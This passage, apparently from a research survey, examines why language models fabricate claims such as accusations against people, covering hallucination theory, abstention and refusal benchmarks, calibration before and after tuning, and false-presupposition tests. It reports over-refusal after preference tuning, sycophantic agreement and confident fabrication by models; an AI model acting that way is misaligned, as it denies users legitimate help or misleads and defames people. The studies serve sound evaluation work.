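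In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue from their analysis that removing errors from the training text and including abstentions would not fix most of the problem. This seems right if the abstentions are added without regard to what the rest of the text contains. If developers added one "I don't know" for every existing example, the singleton rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Fabrications could then become rarer overall, but the model would still have no reason to abstain more about Holdner than about Einstein.

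Developers could instead write abstentions only for people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the training data. The data set would then no longer be the random sample that the theorem assumes, so the bound would not apply. The theorem is therefore compatible with the fact that SYNTH's developers trained a model to abstain on most unfamiliar subjects.

### How well the theorem fits accusations

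The question "Has Senator Ilsa Corrowin been accused of misconduct?" has only one wrong answer, so |E_c| is 1 and the second term of the singleton bound is 2. The singleton rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is negative for every possible training set.

The paper has a theorem for questions with few options, as long as "I don't know" is not one of them. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of the same family could reach, and with two choices that factor is 1. In the previous section's example, 3% of politicians had faced a public accusation. A model that answered "No" about every politician would have an Is-It-Valid error and an error rate of 3% each, and it would never accuse anyone falsely. Unlike a birthday, "no accusation" is a pattern that a model could learn, so there is no mathematical reason to expect it to answer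 "Yes".

The excess of "Yes" must have another source, most likely the difference between the questions people publish and the questions users ask. The theorem assumes that the two have the same distribution, and the paper lists a shift between them as a separate cause of error. In the invented figures used earlier, 65% of the politicians in published questions had been accused. A model that said "Yes" at that rate, with no information about individuals, would falsely accuse 63% of all politicians, since 97% of them have never been accused.

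The theorem fits the details of the story better. Questions like "Who accused her?" and "When did the newspaper report it?" have hundreds of possible wrong answers, and little in the rest of the training text helps identify the right one. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of the good reviews. Nearly all such sentences would be false if a model made them up. A news item about an accusation has the same kinds of detail, such as who, what, when, where and why. A complaint against a town councillor may appear in only one local newspaper, while one against a president appears on thousands of pages. The training data is therefore likely to omit more facts about people like the councillor entirely, so the theorem predicts that a model will invent more details about them.

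The argument does not require the candidate answers to be equally likely. Kalai and Vempala assume only that no unseen fact is far more probable than the average one. This matters because some accusations, such as misuse of money, are more common than others, such as piracy.

The theorem also assumes that every question has a correct answer, which is a more serious mismatch. Corrowin does not exist, and most real politicians have no accuser to name. Kalai and Vempala mention a prompt that asks for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no true completion, and treat such prompts as a further cause of hallucination that their mathematical model does not cover. So the theorem helps to explain why the details are false once a language model has started to describe an accusation, but it does not predict how often a language model will start.

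The singleton bound also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known fabrications. Real references are rarely singletons, because authors list their work on web pages, in CVs and in indexes. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. The bound may also fail to explain invented newspaper articles about a scandal, since real articles tend to appear on several pages too.

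*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the 2023 theory, notes that in the original framework a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that standard, a true accusation would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia had never mentioned it. The 2025 paper avoids this by defining errors as plausible falsehoods.

### Next-word prediction and inevitability

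The 2025 paper argues that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, in whatever order the model produces the words. People often summarize the work as proof that next-word prediction causes hallucination, a reading the paper rejects in a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete". Any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-word probabilities, so producing one word at a time doesn't add errors by itself. Kalai and Vempala had made the same point about training. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training on tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective.

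Kalai and Vempala argue that statistics do not force a model to begin a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully. They accept that a transformer, the design behind most large language models, may still do so because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Their argument is therefore consistent with the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where an early "Yes" led assistants into false justifications.

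Later descriptions of the work are less precise. The Nature abstract states that "next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination", and *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, lists next-word pretraining as the reason hallucinations arise. The theorem has not changed, so "next-word pretraining" is probably best read as shorthand for fitting a model to text.

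The theorem rules out a model that is both calibrated and free of errors on arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that every language model must fabricate. Despite its title, the 2023 paper warns that its result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The 2025 paper describes a system that would never fabricate, because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The summary of Vempala's December 2025 talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is similarly limited, stating that pretrained models must hallucinate on content they can't classify as valid or invalid. Training after pretraining can break the link by making δ large, though the 2025 paper argues that exam-style grading works against this.

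Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration in this theorem means that the model's output matches the frequencies in its training text. An assistant that says it has no information about Corrowin departs from those frequencies, but its stated confidence can still be accurate.

### Breadth and validity

A separate line of theory concerns what a text generator must give up to avoid false output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) treats the problem as a game without probabilities. The true language, K, is one of a list of possible languages, each a set of strings. An opponent reveals members of K one by one, and the algorithm must keep producing new strings. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to K. If K were the set of true sentences about politicians, a successful algorithm would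 eventually stop producing false accusations about them.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed without ever finding out which language is K. It does this by restricting its output to smaller and smaller sets of strings, so the output becomes valid but may become very narrow. Engineers call a similar failure mode collapse, where a model produces only a few kinds of output. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed that for many collections of languages, no algorithm can be valid and also have breadth, which means, roughly, that it becomes able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. For these collections, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

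An algorithm need not lose all breadth, however. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured breadth by density, the share of K that the output covers in the long run. For example, the even numbers have a density of one half among the whole numbers, while the perfect squares, though infinite in number, have a density of zero. Earlier algorithms could produce output with zero density in K, but Kleinberg and Wei found one whose output always has a positive density. Researchers were still studying how much breadth is possible in November 2026, when *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examined the question using two different notions of density.

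The trade-off is intuitive for accusations, since a model that mentions one only when it could not possibly be false will leave out many true ones. But these results don't give a rate for either kind of failure, and the algorithms in the proofs are very different from pretraining. They also don't explain why a base model ends up favoring breadth. The calibration argument does, because to match the frequencies of real text, a model must give some probability to facts missing from its training data, which it cannot distinguish from falsehoods.

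### Experiments and criticism

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on models small enough to control completely. Each fact was a row of film data listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the previous one alone, on samples of 10,000 rows and varied how often rows repeated. Such a model can easily join the start of one true row to the end of another and so credit a film to the wrong director. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false rows rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

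A fabrication rate of 50% where every fact is a singleton does not contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But it does make the singleton rate alone a poor predictor of the actual fabrication rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not test it strictly, having found that the size of each effect varied a good deal with the model and the data.

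They then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer fabrications. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced fabrications by roughly 40%. This is consistent with the theory, since more miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate, but a lower minimum doesn't guarantee a lower rate. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's base models, the same late repetition increased fabrications, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%.

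These experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions better than the exact numbers. None of them involved pretraining a large model or using training text that contained "I don't know". They were also not fully independent of the theory's authors, Kalai and Vempala. Miao and Kearns thank both for discussions, and the published version lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match Kalai's and Vempala's initials and affiliations.

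A forum post from April 2026, *Paper close reading*, raises several doubts about the 2025 paper. Its author had read only the abstract and introduction, and acknowledged that the rest of the paper might answer them. One doubt was that the reduction to classification might be trivial, since anyone can turn a generator into a classifier by setting a threshold. The proof is about a page long and mostly adds up probabilities. This is not a flaw, but it means the reduction explains little without the arguments about singletons and calibration.

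The post also suggests that hallucination probably stems from the rarity of "I don't know" in pretraining text rather than from random facts. That rarity helps explain why a base model answers at all, and the theorem includes it as an α_c close to 1. The theorem adds an estimate of how often the answers must be wrong. The post also raises the question of how the theory deals with a model's limited capacity. The paper treats this as a separate source of error, with letter counting as its example. DeepSeek-V3, which processes tokens rather than letters, repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related model R1, which spells the word out first, counted them correctly.

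The post's author also repeated the paper's opening test, which asks for Kalai's birthday only if the model knows it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they did not know. DeepSeek's chat model invented a date three times in a row, but said it did not know when the prompt explicitly offered that option. All three are assistants, so their answers show what later training and a better prompt can do, but neither confirm nor refute a theorem about base models.

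## Experiments on the same model before and after instruction tuning

To separate what pretraining taught a model from what later training added, researchers put the same questions to a base model and to the assistant its developers made from it. The two share a design and nearly all of their training text, so a difference between their answers should come from tuning or from how the researchers asked. Researchers have made such comparisons for abstaining, refusing and confidence, with mixed results.

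### Abstaining on questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 questions in all. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody can know, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. Others leave out a fact needed to answer them, and the team made more of this last kind by taking math and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

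A second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply abstained. Its instructions were to count "I don't know", a correction such as "Leopards don't have wings", or an answer that expressed enough doubt as abstaining. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the team also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60/65, or 92%. Most models had high precision.

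To compare training stages, the team tested Llama 3.1 base models in two sizes and Tülu 3, a series of open assistants built from them. Tülu's developers published a version of each model after each of three tuning stages. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable. The third is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as math problems. The table shows average results for these models and for the assistants that Meta made from the same base models.

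| Version | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Meta's assistant | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

Tülu's tuning raised recall by 7 percentage points in the smaller model and 17 in the larger. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model's average recall was nearly unchanged because recall rose for most kinds of unanswerable question but fell sharply for those with missing facts, which make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 question sets. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's tuning data contained too few questions of that kind. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which tries to trace abstention to individual training examples, notes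 that researchers have hardly explored how ordinary tuning data changes abstention.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered average recall by one or two points. The drop is small, but rewarding definite answers could plausibly teach a model to give them. Meta's tuning of the same 8B base model produced a recall of 66%, 15 points above the finished Tülu model, so how much a model learns to abstain depends heavily on the tuning recipe. Tülu may have had an advantage, because its tuning data included the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset that supplies seven of the benchmark's question sets.

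The base models' scores are the least certain figures in the table. The team applied chat templates to the tuned models, so the base models presumably received bare questions. A base model might follow the question about the 2050 Olympics with more questions about sport, which the judge would have to classify as abstaining or not. The researchers checked the judge only on replies from assistants. The judge's instructions also included the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, which might have influenced its scoring of unclear cases. The 8B base model's recall of 44% therefore does not show that it recognized 44% of the unanswerable questions.

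AbstentionBench is also an imperfect guide to questions about obscure people. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which trains a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer, notes that the benchmark sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. Who will host the 2050 Olympics is unanswerable because nobody knows, but a real councillor's record may be public even if a model has never learned it. By that standard, a model that admits it doesn't know the public record has abstained when it should have answered.

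Size made little difference to abstention among Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants. Recall was 66% for the 8B version, 64% for the 70B and 68% for the 405B. A larger model should be able to answer questions about more councillors, but these results don't suggest that it will be better at abstaining when it can't.

### Reasoning training

Training a model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers had a larger effect, but it lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the assistants they came from. Recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B to 43% in s1.1. The paper gives the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points.

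The reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer did not. In one math problem with a missing fact, s1.1 invented the fact and solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, while its abstention stayed flat or declined. The test procedure may have caused part of the drop, because it inserted the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning, which makes an answer a likely continuation. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also did not show a large drop. Its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model.

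The models in these comparisons are now old, and researchers have since tried to fix the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such rewards improved abstention, and its tests include AbstentionBench. This fits the earlier finding that more reasoning did not help s1.1 abstain.

### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal also increases with tuning, but many base models already refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al.) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions. It used greedy decoding and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding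 to something about the harmful ones.

Matching opening phrases is a rough way to measure refusals. It misses refusals in unusual words, and it counts "I cannot understand the question" as a refusal. Kissane and colleagues also looked through the replies as a check, and warn against giving much weight to the exact rates for base models.

Refusal rates also differ widely between models. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), base versions of Qwen, LLaMA and Ministral refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of 200 harmful requests. Tuning raised all three rates, but Qwen's could rise by at most 2.5 points. Someone who tested only that Qwen model could conclude that tuning has almost no effect on refusal.

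### Why base models refuse

One explanation is that pretraining data contains chatbot text, which is likely for recent models. Some developers add such text on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes pretraining dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The developers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations so that a model could learn the behavior outside a chatbot format. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining data included passages of safety reflection. Attacks drew harmful text from one version 2.9% of the time and from another 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model. Pretraining data can therefore make a model behave more safely before any tuning.

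Chatbot text cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 7B refused too, and its training text largely predates ChatGPT. In a follow-up test reported in the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". Pythia's training text, a public collection called the Pile, also predates ChatGPT. One commenter searched the Pile for similar refusals and found none.

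Filtering of the training data could also explain the refusals. Suppose 100 training passages contain a request for help with a crime, and the reply helps in 80 of them and refuses in 20. If a filter removes 60 of the helpful replies and no refusals, the share of refusals rises from 20% to 50%. A commenter proposed this kind of explanation for Gemma 2, whose developers filtered out "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The commenter later withdrew the argument because of the LLaMA 1 result, but still thought that filtering might explain part of what newer models do.

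The third explanation is that the base model imitates the assistants in ordinary writing, including human ones, who often turn down improper requests. A refusal is therefore a likely continuation once the prompt presents the speaker as an assistant. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably refuse less often if the prompt presented the speaker as a "henchman". Nobody in the discussion tested this, but the follow-up on Pythia did change how the prompt described the speaker. When the prompt opened by describing an artificial intelligence assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests, up from 13%.

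This is good evidence for imitation, since the weights stayed the same and only the description changed. It is weaker evidence that Pythia recognized harm. Many of its refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning replies that it did not understand or could not help. The follow-up gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same description, so Pythia may have refused those too.

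The three explanations are compatible. Imitation can explain why older models refuse at all. Chatbot text and filtering can explain why some newer ones refuse more often and more fluently. For the question about Senator Corrowin, the Pythia result supports the *TruthfulQA* finding that the right description, such as that of a careful professor, can make a base model decline to answer.

### The effect of the prompt

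The new description raised Pythia's refusal rate by 87 points, while the average gap between base models and chat versions in the original experiment was 42 points. Changing the prompt can therefore affect refusal rates more than tuning does, which is a problem for any comparison that gives the two versions different prompts.

Researchers have no neutral prompt for a base model, which may not treat a bare question or a chat template as a request for an answer. Labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" suggest a character, and a description of the assistant suggests a more specific one. Kissane and colleagues removed the description from LLaMA 1's prompt because they thought it would help the base model too much. That was reasonable for testing what the model does by default, but a test of what it can do could reasonably have included the description.

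A model's sensitivity to a question's wording is different from its sensitivity to the setting in which the question appears. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared how the base and chat versions of Llama 2 answered rephrased questions and found that the chat version's answers varied more with the phrasing. A base model might therefore give similar answers to "Has she been accused?" and "Has anyone accused her?", yet answer quite differently if the question appears in a transcript with a careful archivist.

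A better experiment includes a third condition, in which the tuned model receives the same prompt as the base model. Comparing the two models on that prompt measures the effect of tuning, and comparing the tuned model with and without the chat template measures the effect of the template. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used this design to study confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues report no such condition, and Kissane and colleagues used the same prompt for both versions only with Qwen.

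### Confidence before and after tuning

Researchers have known for several years that tuning can damage calibration. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* traces the finding to two early works. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that pretrained models were well calibrated when asked in a suitable way. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found good calibration after pretraining and much worse calibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the GPT-4 report recorded this loss but did not analyze how the model's probabilities had shifted.

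The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. It makes another 40 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 20 right. Only the first group has a gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

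Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE for six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They read the models' confidence directly from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Version and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Tuned model, same prompt as the base model | 71.8% | 0.19 |
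| Tuned model with chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Tuning itself causes most of the loss of calibration, and the template adds a little. The loss varied greatly between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with tuning and the template, while in Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.06 to 0.42. All six tuned models were more accurate than their base versions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep degrading calibration as long as developers do not measure it.

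A base model's good calibration does not help someone who reads a single answer, because the text does not show the probabilities. Asking the model how sure it is does not solve this. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with their templates. Both are poor, so if a base model added "I am 90% sure" to a story about Corrowin, the reader would learn little from it.

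An assistant asked to check its own story may also be biased toward it. The same team showed tuned models a question with the same answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. An assistant might therefore review an accusation more skeptically when a user pastes it into a new message than when the assistant has just made it. This is an inference from multiple-choice questions, but it is easy to test.

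### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, but a report about a senator takes many tokens, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. For each question, the team sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, whether written as "Paris" or "It's Paris", the confidence is 70%.

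The team ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia and math questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. Base models also lost their calibration on math problems when they reasoned step by step. According to the researchers, a model can be calibrated in this sense only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It cannot do this for a hard problem until it has worked through the steps.

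Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and a version that also had DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because the next-token loss favors calibration, and supervised fine-tuning keeps that loss while DPO does not.

A reward for correct answers works differently. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Under the next-token loss, the model does best by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it instead receives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and gives A with probability q, its expected score is

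0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so the model should always answer A, which makes its confidence 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%. If "I don't know" earned 0.7 points, always abstaining would be best. In this simple example, the same kind of training can make the model always abstain or always guess, depending on the points. Real tuning is less extreme, since developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

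If the results carry over to obscure people, sampling a base model repeatedly could reveal that an answer was made up. Fifty answers to "Who accused Senator Corrowin?" should name many different accusers, and that disagreement would be a warning. The method would be less useful for checking whether anyone had accused her at all. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, about 65% of the answers would describe an accusation, and these would all be grouped together as the same answer. Every prompt in these experiments also included five worked examples, which established that an answer should follow. The experiments therefore show how well base models distribute their confidence among answers, but give little idea of how often they would decline to answer.

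### The probability of a wrong first token

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examines individual mistakes on trivia questions. It selects cases in which a model gave a total probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer, but greedy decoding chose a different token. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split a total probability of about 0.5 among the tokens "Saint", "St" and "C", so greedy decoding chose the wrong token "Mos", which had a probability of 0.31.

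When a wrong token ranked first, base models assigned it a probability near 0.30 at every size. In tuned Qwen models, that probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest, and in tuned Llama models from 0.33 to 0.49. Greater size therefore seems to make these mistakes more confident only after tuning.

These cases are only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' errors. The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the four smaller ones, so size is not the only difference between them. Base models often begin with filler words, so their first token may not be the start of an answer. The scoring counts any trivia reply without the right answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Some of the confident wrong tokens could therefore be the start of an abstention, although the paper's examples are all wrong answers.

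Even so, the results fit the calibration studies. Tuning can make a model decline more often and become more confident in the wrong answers it still gives. If a wrong opening has a probability of 0.30, two independent samples at temperature 1 will both begin with it about 9% of the time. At 0.57, they will do so about 32% of the time. A user who regenerates a wrong answer to check it would therefore see it change less often with the tuned model. An assistant may be safer than its base model on average, but the false accusations it still makes may be harder to spot.

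No study here measures both effects on the same questions. The multiple-choice tests do not let models abstain, and *AbstentionBench* does not report how much probability a model gave to its wrong answers. So it is unclear whether tuned models abstain on the questions where they would otherwise have been confidently wrong, or mainly on others.

### Questions about real people

None of these comparisons covers accusations against people. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, ran a closer test. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they checked by hand for defamation of private people before releasing the models. They posed as a user looking up a real person and used a two-stage prompt about a lawsuit that did not exist. They also checked whether the models would give partly correct information that identified a private person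 but got the person's biography wrong.

The models almost always rejected the idea of the lawsuit, except in Serbian written in Cyrillic, which the team included as a language with little training data. In most tests they declined to give information about the person, though results varied considerably between languages and names. The report does not include rates or the number of names tested. It also covers only the release candidates, which had already been tuned, so it cannot show whether the base models would have invented a lawsuit.

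The models may decline so often because training made them more likely to refuse in general. In the same report, Xu and colleagues tracked refusals on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much. The 8B model refused 3.6% of the prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 7.6% after reinforcement learning and 79.0% after DPO. For the 70B model, the rates were 2.9%, 24.7% and 67.6%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the team considers only the trend meaningful. A model that refuses so readily might decline to discuss a private person's lawsuits even when the lawsuits are real.

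The Apertus team has published the base models and the versions from the intermediate stages, so other researchers could put the lawsuit questions to each of them. A good experiment would use one plain prompt for every version, then repeat the test with the chat template on the tuned versions. It would ask about invented people, real people with no known accusations against them, and public figures with well-documented accusations, and would count accusations, denials, abstentions and refusals separately. If DPO reduced false accusations but not true reports, the model would have learned something about the limits of its knowledge, but if DPO reduced both by the same amount, the model would probably have learned to avoid the subject.

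## Tests with questions that take wrongdoing for granted

Xu and colleagues judged Apertus better than other widely used open models at rejecting their imaginary lawsuit. Their prompt treated the lawsuit as real, which makes it harder for a model to decline than asking whether a lawsuit exists. Three questions about the invented Senator Corrowin show the difference.

| Question | What it takes for granted | Likely continuation |
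|---|---|---|
| "What is Senator Corrowin known for?" | She exists and has a reputation | A short profile |
| "Has Senator Corrowin been accused of fraud?" | She exists | "Yes" or "No", then a report |
| "When was Senator Corrowin convicted of fraud?" | She exists and a court convicted her | A year |

After the open question, a base model would probably invent a home state, a committee and a bill or two. These details would be false, but a crime would appear only about as often as it does in profiles of senators. The yes/no question mentions fraud but can still be answered "No". After the loaded question, the natural continuation is a year, and even an answer as short as "In 2014" asserts a crime. To reject the conviction, the model would have to begin with something like "She was never" or "There is no record". These openings are probably rare in published answers, because people who ask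 when a conviction happened have usually heard that there was one.

A presupposition is what linguists call something a sentence takes for granted. It still holds when the sentence is negated. "Corrowin regrets the fraud" and "Corrowin doesn't regret the fraud" both imply that there was a fraud. Some yes/no questions are therefore loaded too, since answering either yes or no to "Does Senator Corrowin regret the fraud?" implies that the fraud happened. Even a reply that declines to answer can accept the premise. For example, "I don't know when she was convicted" still implies that she was convicted. A good test therefore has to record whether the reply rejects the premise.

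Real questions can imply wrongdoing more vaguely. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), ChatGPT invented a prison sentence for the Australian Brian Hood when asked what role he had in a bribery scandal.

### False premises about politicians

For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked three assistants questions in German about party leaders. Every question took for granted that a leader had done something at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech or performing magic. The team used 23 triggers, which are words or constructions that carry a presupposition, such as "regret" or "when". Combining these with three sentence forms, two levels of plausibility and eight party pairings produced 1,104 prompts, and each assistant answered every prompt three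 times. Seven annotators judged whether each reply accepted the falsehood, rejected it or did neither clearly.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested the same models on what parties stand for. The facts came from a German voting-advice tool that recorded the parties' positions on 38 claims before the 2024 European election. For each position, the team wrote two direct questions, one with the right answer "Yes" and one with the right answer "No". They also wrote 882 loaded questions. In one, they asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports. Again, each model answered every question three times.

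| Model | Conference falsehoods accepted | Rejected | Party-position falsehoods accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 84% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 16% | 31% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 2% | 64% | 10% |

The remaining replies were unclear, including almost half of Llama's replies about party positions.

GPT-4o accepted falsehoods about party positions four times as often as falsehoods about conferences. Plausibility explains this better than sentence construction does. In the conference study, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the falsehoods about likely activities such as speeches, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones such as karaoke. For Llama, the figures were 58% and 43%. Sentence construction is unlikely to be the main reason because the questions about positions all used verbs such as "discover" and "resent", and when the conference questions used verbs of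 that type, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the falsehoods. Fraud by a politician is an ordinary subject for a news report, so a false premise about it may also be plausible, but neither study tested accusations.

The type of trigger mattered less consistently. GPT-4o accepted the most falsehoods after verbs like "resent" and the fewest, 4%, after quantifiers. Llama accepted the most, 67%, after what the paper calls interaction particles. The type of trigger had almost no reliable effect once the other factors were accounted for. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not compare high stakes with low ones, so it can't show whether the stakes affect a model's answers. Sieker and colleagues expected people to reject these falsehoods outright but did not test any human participants.

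### When the model can state the fact

A model might accept a falsehood because it never learned the truth. The direct questions help to check this, since each model gave six direct answers about every fact. When all six of GPT-4o's direct answers were right, it rejected the matching falsehood on all three tries for 53% of the loaded questions. For the other 47%, it accepted the falsehood or gave an unclear reply at least once. Mistral did worse. Even when all six of its direct answers were right, its most common result was to accept the falsehood on every try.

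Knowledge still made a large difference to GPT-4o. When at most one of its six direct answers was right, it accepted the falsehood on all three tries for 85% of the loaded questions. When two or three were right, which is about what guessing would produce, it did so for 41%. These questions are the closest to one about Corrowin, because the model has no reliable information either way. Lachenmaier and colleagues counted an admission of ignorance as a rejection, so GPT-4o could have done well on them by saying that it didn't know.

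GPT-4o and Mistral also leaned toward "Yes" on the direct questions. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when the correct answer was "Yes" and 64% of the time when it was "No". Mistral was right 80% and 43% of the time, while Llama was close to 50% on both. The team compares this to the way people avoid contradicting each other out of politeness. The results fit that explanation, but the models could also have learned to agree from raters who preferred agreement. Whatever the cause, a lean toward "Yes" could produce false accusations even when the question isn't loaded.

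### Stronger wording and newer models

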